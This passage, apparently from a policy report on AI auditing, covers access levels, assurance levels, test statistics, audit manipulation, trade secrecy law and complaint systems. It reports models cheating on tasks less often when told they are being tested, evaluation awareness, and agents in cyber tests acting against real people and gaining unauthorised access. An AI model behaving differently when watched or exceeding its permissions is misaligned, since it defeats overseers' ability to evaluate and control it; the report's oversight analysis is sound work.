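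A classifier's success is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in the model without affecting its answers. A classifier may also fail because it is badly built. Casper and colleagues conceded in 2024 that these methods were imperfect and that nobody had worked out how to analyse large models thoroughly.

Their case for letting auditors retrain a model is stronger. Several studies they cite found that retraining a model on a few harmful examples could almost entirely undo the developer's training to make it withhold harmful knowledge. A black-box test of the finished model would miss this weakness, which matters if the model's parameters leak or the developer lets customers retrain it.

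Documents and data can show an auditor where to look. If an unrepresentative group supplied the judgments used in training, for example, the auditor knows which biases to test for. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets found hateful content and child abuse material that others had overlooked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access produces evidence about the specific system, works on any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since the minimum may not be enough. How much more an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. The hospital's auditor, for instance, needs hiring records rather than the model's parameters.

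Later work has tried to define sufficient access more precisely, partly because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model from the information and time that evaluators receive. They propose three levels:

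- **AL1:** black-box access and minimal information, which might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **AL2:** grey-box access and substantial information, for a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3:** white-box access and comprehensive information, for the largest jumps or where the decision to release depends on the result.

Short deadlines can limit auditors as seriously as restricted access. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run tests they have already built, but they have little time to design new ones or investigate odd results.

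Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators should normally get the same access as the developer's own testers. Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers and would benefit from this access, but the principle is reasonable because an evaluator with weaker tools than the developer cannot properly check the developer's results. The European Commission can already demand that its own experts get the same access as a developer's employees, but evaluators who work by private agreement have to negotiate for it.

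### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit of a frontier developer:

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off, and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
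| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, decision records and interviews across departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, the training data and authority to examine any decision | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
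| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group might include, for example, any company that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with significant early investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

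The higher levels also cover more of the company. A clean result for a developer's main chatbot reveals little about an internal model that has fewer safeguards and wider permissions. At AAL-1, auditors examine one system and rely largely on what the company tells them about the rest. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so even an AAL-2 audit is much better at finding carelessness than fraud.

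The Illinois audit law does not specify a level of assurance. A finding that a developer "substantially complied" could follow three weeks of reading documents or six months of tests, and readers will have to work out which from the auditor's description of its methods. The AALs would make that easier, but they are expert judgments about confidence and have no measured error rates.

### How much a clean test proves

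For some tests, auditors can calculate how much confidence a clean result deserves. Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate *p*, and an auditor runs *n* independent trials without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an auditor runs *n* trials and sees no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out one in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 trials.

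For a widely used product, even a low upper bound on the failure rate allows many failures. If a chatbot answers 10 million medical questions a day, a failure rate just under one in 1,000 means almost 10,000 bad answers a day. Running enough trials is also a practical problem. Auditors can ask thousands of short questions quickly with a script, but an AI agent may need hours to finish one realistic task, and a person may have to check the result.

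The formula depends on assumptions that audits often break. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The formula assumes, for example, that the trials are independent. If an auditor writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times, there are 3,000 trials, but the system may treat all 30 versions of a question alike. If it does, the auditor has effectively run 100 trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

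The bound also assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose the auditor of the hospital's hiring tool creates 3,000 applications, none with a long career break, and the tool reads them all correctly. The calculated bound is 0.1%, or at most 10 of the hospital's 10,000 yearly applicants. But if 8% of the real applicants have had a long career break and the tool misreads a quarter of their applications, it fails 200 people, 20 times as many as the bound allows. Running 30,000 trials of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in the bound without revealing these failures.

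The bound also applies only to the version that the auditor tested. If the auditor had used perfectly representative applications in February, the result would have been correct until the developer's March update. A developer can also change an AI product without altering the model itself, by editing the standing instructions, relaxing a filter, connecting a new tool or sending some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift", and any of these changes could raise the failure rate.

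An average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk of deliberate misuse, because it assumes that requests arrive more or less at random, while an attacker keeps trying until a request works and can then reuse or share it. A developer could truthfully report one failure in 100,000 ordinary requests and still have a model that a determined attacker can misuse within a day. A more informative measure of this risk is how much effort skilled testers needed to make the safeguards fail.

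### When the company interferes with the test

A company has a reason to behave better while it is being audited, and it often controls both the system and the auditor's access to it. Several papers have examined how a dishonest company could use that control to pass a fairness audit. These studies are theoretical and experimental, and they do not accuse particular firms.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a platform that can recognise an auditor's queries and answer them with a different model from the one its users get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who has only the platform's audit interface cannot detect this as long as the altered answers meet the fairness threshold, because a fair model could have given the same answers.

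The company may need to alter very few answers to hide a disparity. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the example of 400 queries divided equally between two groups, in which changing two answers hides a disparity of one percentage point. The hospital's tool had a much larger disparity, but hiding it would still take few changes. If the auditor submitted 200 applications from each age group, the tool would, without manipulation, pass 60 younger people and 36 older ones, an impact ratio of 0.6. Passing 12 more older applicants during the test would raise the ratio to 0.8.

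One defence is to include queries whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from the company's public service. These are called canaries. Suppose the company alters *m* of *n* answers and the auditor has *k* canaries, each of which is effectively present in the audit with probability *q*. The chance of catching at least one altered answer is:

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

If the company alters 12 of 400 answers and every canary is present (*q* = 1), the auditor has a 46% chance of noticing with 20 canaries and a 95% chance with 100. If the company alters only two answers, 100 canaries give a 39% chance. Canaries are therefore good at exposing large deceptions, but a company that is only slightly over the limit can probably still cheat.

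A company that supplies records instead of answering queries can choose which ones to hand over. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that the company can assemble a sample that looks representative and passes the fairness test even though the full dataset fails. This is a particular concern in hiring audits, where the employer or the vendor holds the records. The paper recommends that auditors not let the company select the sample freely, and that they keep the right to see the full dataset or request more of it. It describes a larger sample as the most effective practical defence, although statistical tests still could not detect some carefully constructed samples.

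*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a method for auditing a platform that might manipulate its answers. The platform must give the same answer whenever the auditor repeats a query. After each answer, the auditor works out which models could have produced all the answers so far and can use this to choose the next query. The audit resists manipulation if all the remaining models have nearly the same fairness score, because the platform would gain almost nothing by switching between them. The method requires some knowledge of what type of model the platform uses. It suits a hiring tool with fixed scores better than a chatbot, which may answer the same question in different ways even without manipulation.

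### When the model recognises a test

An AI model may behave differently when tested, even if its developer is honest. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that help overseers catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than expected.

Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its measured failure rate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions also stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement had little effect on the previous version, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days,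 and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, an auditor who saw only the 7% would underestimate the cheating rate almost fivefold, and running more trials of the same kind would not correct the error.

White-box access can help auditors estimate the size of this effect. In an experiment Apollo Research conducted with OpenAI, a model misbehaved considerably more often when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from its written reasoning. An ordinary user cannot edit a model's reasoning in this way.

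Developers can also look for signs of test recognition inside the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated review of the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests. An outsider with black-box access could not have produced that figure. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated whether the recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without a better estimate, readers cannot correct for any bias in the test results.

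### Unannounced tests, live samples and repeated audits

Auditors can make it harder for a company to give them special treatment by testing without warning. If they use ordinary customer accounts, the company has no obvious way to recognize them and switch to a more careful model. They can then compare the public service's answers with those from the official audit interface, which gives them a second source of evidence that a single-interface audit lacks. To test a hiring tool this way, auditors would submit fictional applications, much as researchers did in the résumé experiments, although a vendor's terms of use may forbid it. Unannounced visits, which PIP's certifier never made, can also make it harder for a company to prepare its records and procedures specially for auditors.

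A model may still be able to distinguish an unannounced test from real use, but records of real use avoid this problem. A random sample of 3,000 decisions from last month's logs also avoids the main weakness of invented test cases, because it reflects what users did. If all 3,000 are correct, the 3/*n* bound applies to that month's error rate. The auditor must choose the sample and check that the logs are complete, as METR did when it traced randomly chosen messages back to their transcripts.

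Live samples also have drawbacks. They contain personal information, and someone has to judge each case. At five minutes each, 3,000 cases take 250 hours. Some failures, such as a bias against older applicants, don't show up in a single record. Rare but catastrophic uses may not appear in the sample, so auditors still need deliberate tests for those.

Because products change between yearly audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to the rate of change:

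- Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year.
- A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review.
- Software would continuously monitor settings and behaviour that can change from day to day.

Each certificate would name the model version and safeguards it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after an important change. This is a sensible way to handle configuration drift, but the field has not agreed on how large a change must be to count as important. Auditors will spend their time on trivial changes if every edited instruction triggers a review, but they could miss faults in smaller updates if only a new model does.

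### Is deeper access worth the risk?

Deeper access creates commercial risks for the developer. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can use grey-box data to work out details of a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk, because competitors regularly recruit them. Confidentiality terms and secure testing facilities can reduce these risks, but they take staff time to set up.

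Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. A $5 million programme would cost a company just above Illinois's revenue threshold about 1% of its annual revenue. That is affordable for an audit of a catastrophic risk, but it would be wasteful for most hiring tools.

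Some tests are themselves dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it could resume most of the work.

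Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

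None of these incidents required white-box access. They happened because capable models could reach the internet, in Anthropic's case by mistake, so they support isolating tests securely more than they support denying auditors access to a model's internals. Outside scrutiny also helped uncover one of them. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of relevant records. The company found the fourth incident in those records in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

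## Trade secrecy as a barrier to audits and complaints

Developers often refuse requests from auditors and complainants by saying that the answer would reveal a trade secret. Even a correct claim may not justify a refusal, because trade secret law treats confidential disclosure very differently from public disclosure.

### What trade secret law protects

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen secrets. It protects business or technical information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily work it out. The EU's Directive 2016/943 has much the same test. The information must not be generally known in the trade and must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it.

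Both laws forbid acquiring, using or disclosing a secret improperly, but they generally allow anyone to discover it independently or by studying a product on the market. A researcher who uses a thousand test questions to infer how a public chatbot's filter works has therefore probably not taken a trade secret, although the company's terms of service may forbid the test.

A company can take reasonable measures to protect a secret and still share it. Companies routinely share secrets with employees, suppliers and investors who have signed confidentiality agreements, and an auditor can sign one too. The information keeps its value because competitors still don't have it. Once a company or a government publishes the information, competitors can use it freely and the legal protection ends for good. An auditor's leak could do the same damage. The company could sue the auditor, but a court could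 not make the information secret again.

Both laws also allow for oversight. The EU directive does not override laws that require companies to disclose information to the public or to authorities in the public interest. The American act gives immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. If a recruiter at the hospital suspected illegal discrimination, she could show a regulator the vendor's confidential manual, but the immunity would not cover posting it online.

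### What companies withhold

Companies use the same label for items that differ greatly in how much they would help a competitor:

| What the company withholds | How strong the claim usually is |
|---|---|
| Source code and model parameters | Strong, because a competitor could copy them at once |
| Methods of choosing and cleaning training data | Strong if the methods are unusual and the company can say how |
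| General sources of training data | Weak where competitors use the same public sources |
| The factors in a score and their weights | Moderate, since they took work to develop but outsiders can often infer some of them |
| Overall error rates or impact ratios | Weak, because their main effect is on reputation |
| Details of failed experiments | Moderate, because they could save a competitor time |
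| The fact that an employer uses a certain tool | Very weak, since vendors often advertise their customers |

A company can have good reasons besides trade secrecy for withholding information. For example, publishing a fraud detector's exact weights would help fraudsters even if every competitor already knew them. The company should have to make that security argument separately from any trade secrecy claim.

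Companies have little reason to limit their trade secret claims if nobody checks them. A 2018 Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report on the costs and profits of certain drugs whose prices rose by 10% or more in a year. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. According to a federal appeals court ruling on the law, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (9th Cir. 2025), manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, more than four per report. The industry put the total at over 10,500 by December 2023. The state had never disclosed any of the information claimed as secret. Many of the claims may be valid, but the public cannot tell which.

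### Three challenges to secret scores

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. A program called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. The developer, Northpointe, treated the weights behind the score as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because he could not examine it.

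In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that had gone into the COMPAS program, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not as the deciding factor, and required reports containing its scores to warn them about its secrecy and other limitations. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The warning may make judges more cautious in general, but it does not help them recognise a wrong score.

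Houston's school district used scores from a program called EVAAS, which estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test results, when deciding which teachers' contracts to end. The vendor, SAS, kept the program secret. The expert for teachers who challenged the system saw far more of the code than an individual teacher could, but was still unable to reproduce the scores. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct an error in one teacher's score, because doing so meant rerunning the whole analysis and could change all the other teachers' scores.

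In May 2017 a federal court allowed a trial on the teachers' claim that the district had denied them fair procedures, but rejected their other constitutional claims. It did not order SAS to reveal anything, reasoning that if an agency cannot use a secret algorithm fairly, the remedy is to end the policy and leave the secret intact. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The ruling depended on the teachers' constitutional rights against a public employer, so the bookkeeper could not use it against a private hospital.

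The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has gone furthest towards a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain, and an Austrian court largely agreed in 2019, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the decision because it thought the firm had already provided enough information.

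The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Disclosing a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A firm might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bookkeeper, for example, could have been told that she would have reached an interview if she had not taken a three-year career break, which would have exposed the March fault without disclosing any code.

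A firm that claims the explanation contains a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much to disclose. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The judgment moves the decision about secrecy from the company to someone with no commercial interest in it. It also gives authorities more work, and Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts disputes over when and how companies should consult them. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a recruiter had seriously considered the bookkeeper's application, the hospital could argue that the right did not apply.

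### Secret software in criminal trials

Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets from defendants in criminal cases. The privilege developed in civil cases, often between competitors, and some courts have extended it to criminal ones. Wexler points out that a defendant is seldom a business rival and that judges can already issue protective orders, which limit who may see evidence and what they may do with it. A privilege can keep relevant evidence from the defence altogether, even if a protective order would restrict its use.

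The best argument against requiring firms to disclose source code is that reading it may be a poor way to judge a program's accuracy. The maker of TrueAllele, which interprets mixed DNA samples, says the program has about 170,000 lines of code and that experts can learn more by testing it on samples whose contributors they know. If every defence team could demand the code, leaks would become more likely and firms might stop making such tools.

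Testing gives better evidence of average accuracy than code review does, but a program that does well on average can still fail on the unusual sample in one defendant's case. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's crime laboratory to give the defence the code of the lab's DNA program. The defence expert reported that the program dropped some data from its calculations, which the lab had not disclosed. The lab defended its results. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order. The danger of leaks is therefore a reason for strict protective orders, which Wexler's proposal already allows.

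### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property. Monsanto had given the federal government test data in order to register its pesticides, and objected when the law allowed officials to disclose them. The Court divided the data by date:

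- **Before October 1972**, the law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect it.
- **From then until September 1978**, the law promised to protect data that a company marked as trade secrets, so disclosing them could be a taking.
- **After that**, Monsanto knew that the government might disclose its data and submitted them anyway in exchange for registration.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was to seek compensation. It could not stop the disclosure.

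Tobacco companies won a broader victory in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required them to list the ingredients of each cigarette brand by quantity, and the state could publish the lists if that might benefit public health. A federal appeals court held this unconstitutional. Publication would have destroyed the value of the companies' secret recipes, and according to the leading opinion, permission to keep selling a lawful product was not a fair exchange for that loss.

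The drug companies' challenge to Oregon's law failed in August 2025. The Ninth Circuit considered the law's economic impact, its interference with reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and found that none of these supported the industry. Judge Carlos Bea, who disagreed with much of the ruling, accepted this part because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public interest exception.

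PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in June 2026 the Court asked the federal government whether it should (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). PhRMA (2026) reads the ruling to mean that a drug manufacturer can never have a takings claim over its secrets. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), one question is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack the expectations needed for a takings claim. AI developers have worked under far fewer rules than drug manufacturers, so a decision for Oregon on that ground might not help a state that regulates AI. Elon Musk's company xAI has filed a brief in the case.

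These cases concern publication, or a government's power to publish. Requiring a company to show a secret to an auditor who must keep it confidential is much safer legally, because the company can still keep the secret from its competitors.

### Training data and compelled speech

The First Amendment can protect companies from having to speak as well as from censorship. A disclosure law's chances depend heavily on which of three tests a court applies:

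- **Lenient review** covers purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service. The state generally needs a reasonable justification and must not impose an undue burden.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** covers other commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary.
- **Strict scrutiny** covers most other compelled speech. The law must be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

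One such case concerned California's AB 587, which required social media platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit concluded that X Corp. was likely to show that some of the reporting provisions violated the First Amendment (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). The state agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce them.

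Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources, the number of data points, the collection dates and whether the data include personal information. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, claiming that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak and was too vague. The company published a general summary the next day.

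Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the California law in March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but said xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the company never alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bernal relied on the Oregon drug ruling to treat the summaries as probably commercial speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, but this was not enough to block the law in the meantime.

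The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Ten days later it had published no decision, and the duty to publish remains in force, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Because Bernal relied on the Oregon case, a Supreme Court ruling against Oregon could also weaken California's position.

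Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the law applies to models released since 2022, before it existed, which could strengthen the takings claim. But OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without suing, which makes it harder to argue that compliance necessarily destroys trade secrets. OpenAI's summary names broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and data from users. This protects its secrets well, but an illustrator could not use the summary to find out whether OpenAI had trained on one of her drawings.

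The speech objection may be more serious for audit laws than the trade secrecy objection, because a company can raise it without having a secret. A duty to describe how a service affects elections, as the EU requires of large platforms, would be much more vulnerable in an American court than a duty to publish an impact ratio, which looks like factual information about a product. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's free speech arguments, if accepted, would also call into question the frontier safety laws in California and New York.

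### Five ways to check a secret system

Each of these arrangements lets someone examine a system without making everything public:

| Arrangement | What the public receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential auditor access | A summary of the findings | Readers must trust the auditor |
| Redaction subject to review | The report, with justified gaps | Someone must have the time to review the gaps |
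| Secure room | Whatever the inspectors may report | The host controls the equipment |
| Regulator as custodian | What the regulator decides to release | The regulator may never release anything |
| Cryptographic proof | A verifiable statement about a hidden model | It covers only what the statement says |

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors must keep a platform's information confidential even after the audit ends, but confidentiality may not hinder the audit. A platform must also give regulators its reasons for whatever it removes from the public report. If it thinks a researcher's data request endangers trade secrets, it has 15 days to ask for a change and must propose another way to provide the data or something equally useful. The national coordinator decides whether to grant the change, so the platform cannot refuse on its own.

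Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities, notified bodies and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess a system's risks and do their work, and must delete that data once they no longer need it. These limits are sensible, but early deletion could make it harder to reopen a case when a new complaint arrives.

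Review of redactions works only if companies have to put some effort into claiming trade secrecy. In Illinois, no official will have to approve what developers remove from their audit reports. A regulator could demand a one-line reason for every redaction, check a random sample and fine companies for baseless claims. Oregon's experience suggests that a power to override secrecy achieves little if nobody uses it.

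Secure rooms come from software litigation, where American courts often have experts read source code in a locked room, on a computer with no internet connection and with strict limits on printing. The method prevents most copying, but inspectors depend on the party that runs the room. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, said in 2024 that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased results from the newspaper's searches of the training data. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspaper had requested. A room run by a regulator or a neutral laboratory would avoid such disputes.

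Inspectors in a secure room also need to know that they are examining the product actually in use. Britain had a centre where security-cleared staff inspected the code of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Its oversight board reported in 2018 that the centre could not confirm that the code it inspected matched the software running in British networks.

### A proof about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Suppose the developer of the hospital's tool wants to keep its parameters *W* secret, while an auditor wants to know how the tool scores 3,000 test applications. A typical scheme has five steps:

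1. The developer combines *W* with a random number *r* to produce a short code, *c* = Commit(*W*, *r*), and publishes it. The code, called a commitment, does not reveal *W*, and the developer cannot feasibly find different parameters that match it.
2. The auditor then chooses the test applications *x*₁ to *x*₃₀₀₀. The developer has already published *c*, so it cannot switch to a model designed to pass them.
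3. The developer runs the tool and returns the scores *y*₁ to *y*₃₀₀₀.
4. It also returns a proof that it knows a *W* and an *r* that match *c* and that produce exactly those scores.
5. The auditor's software checks the proof against *c*, the applications and the scores. If the proof passes, the auditor calculates the impact ratio.

The auditor can check the calculation without repeating it. Many proof systems turn it into an equation between two polynomials that are identical only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree *d* or less can agree at no more than *d* points. If the check uses a random point out of *p* possible ones, a false calculation passes with a probability of at most *d*/*p*. If *d* is one billion and *p* is 10⁷⁶, that probability is at most one in 10⁶⁷. In practice, the proof's reliability also depends on whether the software is correct and the cryptographic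 assumptions hold.

Producing the proof is much harder than checking it. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) proved one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and the proof was under 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per application, one machine would take about a month to produce 3,000 proofs. That is practical for a yearly audit, and most hiring tools are much smaller than that model. A chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day would need more than 100,000 machines running constantly to prove one pass for each answer.

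The scheme does not prove that the hospital uses the committed model on real applicants. The developer could attach a proof to every real score, which would take about 2,500 machine hours a year for 10,000 applicants at the same rate. The bookkeeper would then know that the same model had scored her application and the auditor's tests, but not why it had rejected her.

A proof also cannot show that the auditor's test applications resembled real ones. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to training, so a developer can prove that its model was trained on a particular committed dataset. However, the model's architecture has to be public, and the proof cannot show whether the dataset's records were accurate when the developer collected them.

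## Complaints and flaw reports made to the company

The bookkeeper has to complain to the hospital if she wants it to reconsider her rejection, because a cryptographic proof would not make it do so. The most detailed rules on how a company must answer complaints are in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which lets users of online platforms contest moderation decisions. Software makes many of those decisions, so the DSA also provides a complaint channel for one widely deployed kind of AI.

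### How a complaint works under the DSA

Suppose a video platform's classifier mistakes a nurse's film about breast cancer screening for pornography. The platform deletes the film and suspends her account. Her complaint could go through these steps:

1. The platform tells her what it has done and how she can challenge it.
2. She complains to the platform under Article 20. She has at least six months from the decision, and the platform must accept complaints electronically and free of charge, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*.
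3. The platform reviews its decision. Qualified staff must supervise the review, which cannot rely on automation alone. If her complaint shows that she did not deserve the penalty, the platform must reverse it "without undue delay", in the wording reproduced by Prighter.
4. The platform sends her a reasoned decision and tells her about outside dispute bodies.
5. Under Article 21, she can take the case to any certified dispute body that covers the platform and her language. She could also have gone there at once, because the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* confirms that users need not complain to the platform first.
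6. The dispute body asks the platform for the film, and generally has 90 days to decide. Its decision is not binding, but both sides must engage with it in good faith. She can still go to court.

Someone who reports a post as illegal has the same rights if the company rejects the report. The rule on automation is less strict than it appears because it does not specify how much of each complaint a person must read.

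National regulators certify the dispute bodies for up to five years. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, announced another in June 2026 in *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified*. A dispute body must be financially independent of platforms and users. Users pay little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays all the fees.

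This arrangement reverses the usual conflict of interest in auditing. The company pays the dispute body but the complainant chooses it, so a body that wants more cases has a reason to please users. Its members' pay cannot depend on the outcome, which reduces this conflict but does not remove it.

### How often users win

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals for the platforms' own complaint systems and early results from the dispute bodies. Two dispute bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Ireland and User Rights in Germany, have published more detail:

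| Who decided | Period | Cases | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves | First two years of the DSA | 165 million complaints | 30% |
| Dispute bodies, on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | More than 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 decisions | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 decisions | 88% |
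| User Rights | 2025 | 8,749 cases received, about half of them inadmissible | 84% of concluded cases |

The gap between 59% and 88% comes from missing evidence. If a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may issue a "default decision" for the user without judging the content. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), 72% of its decisions were default decisions. The User Rights figure has the same weakness. The 59% is therefore the best guide to how often an outsider disagrees with a platform, although people who take a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than average.

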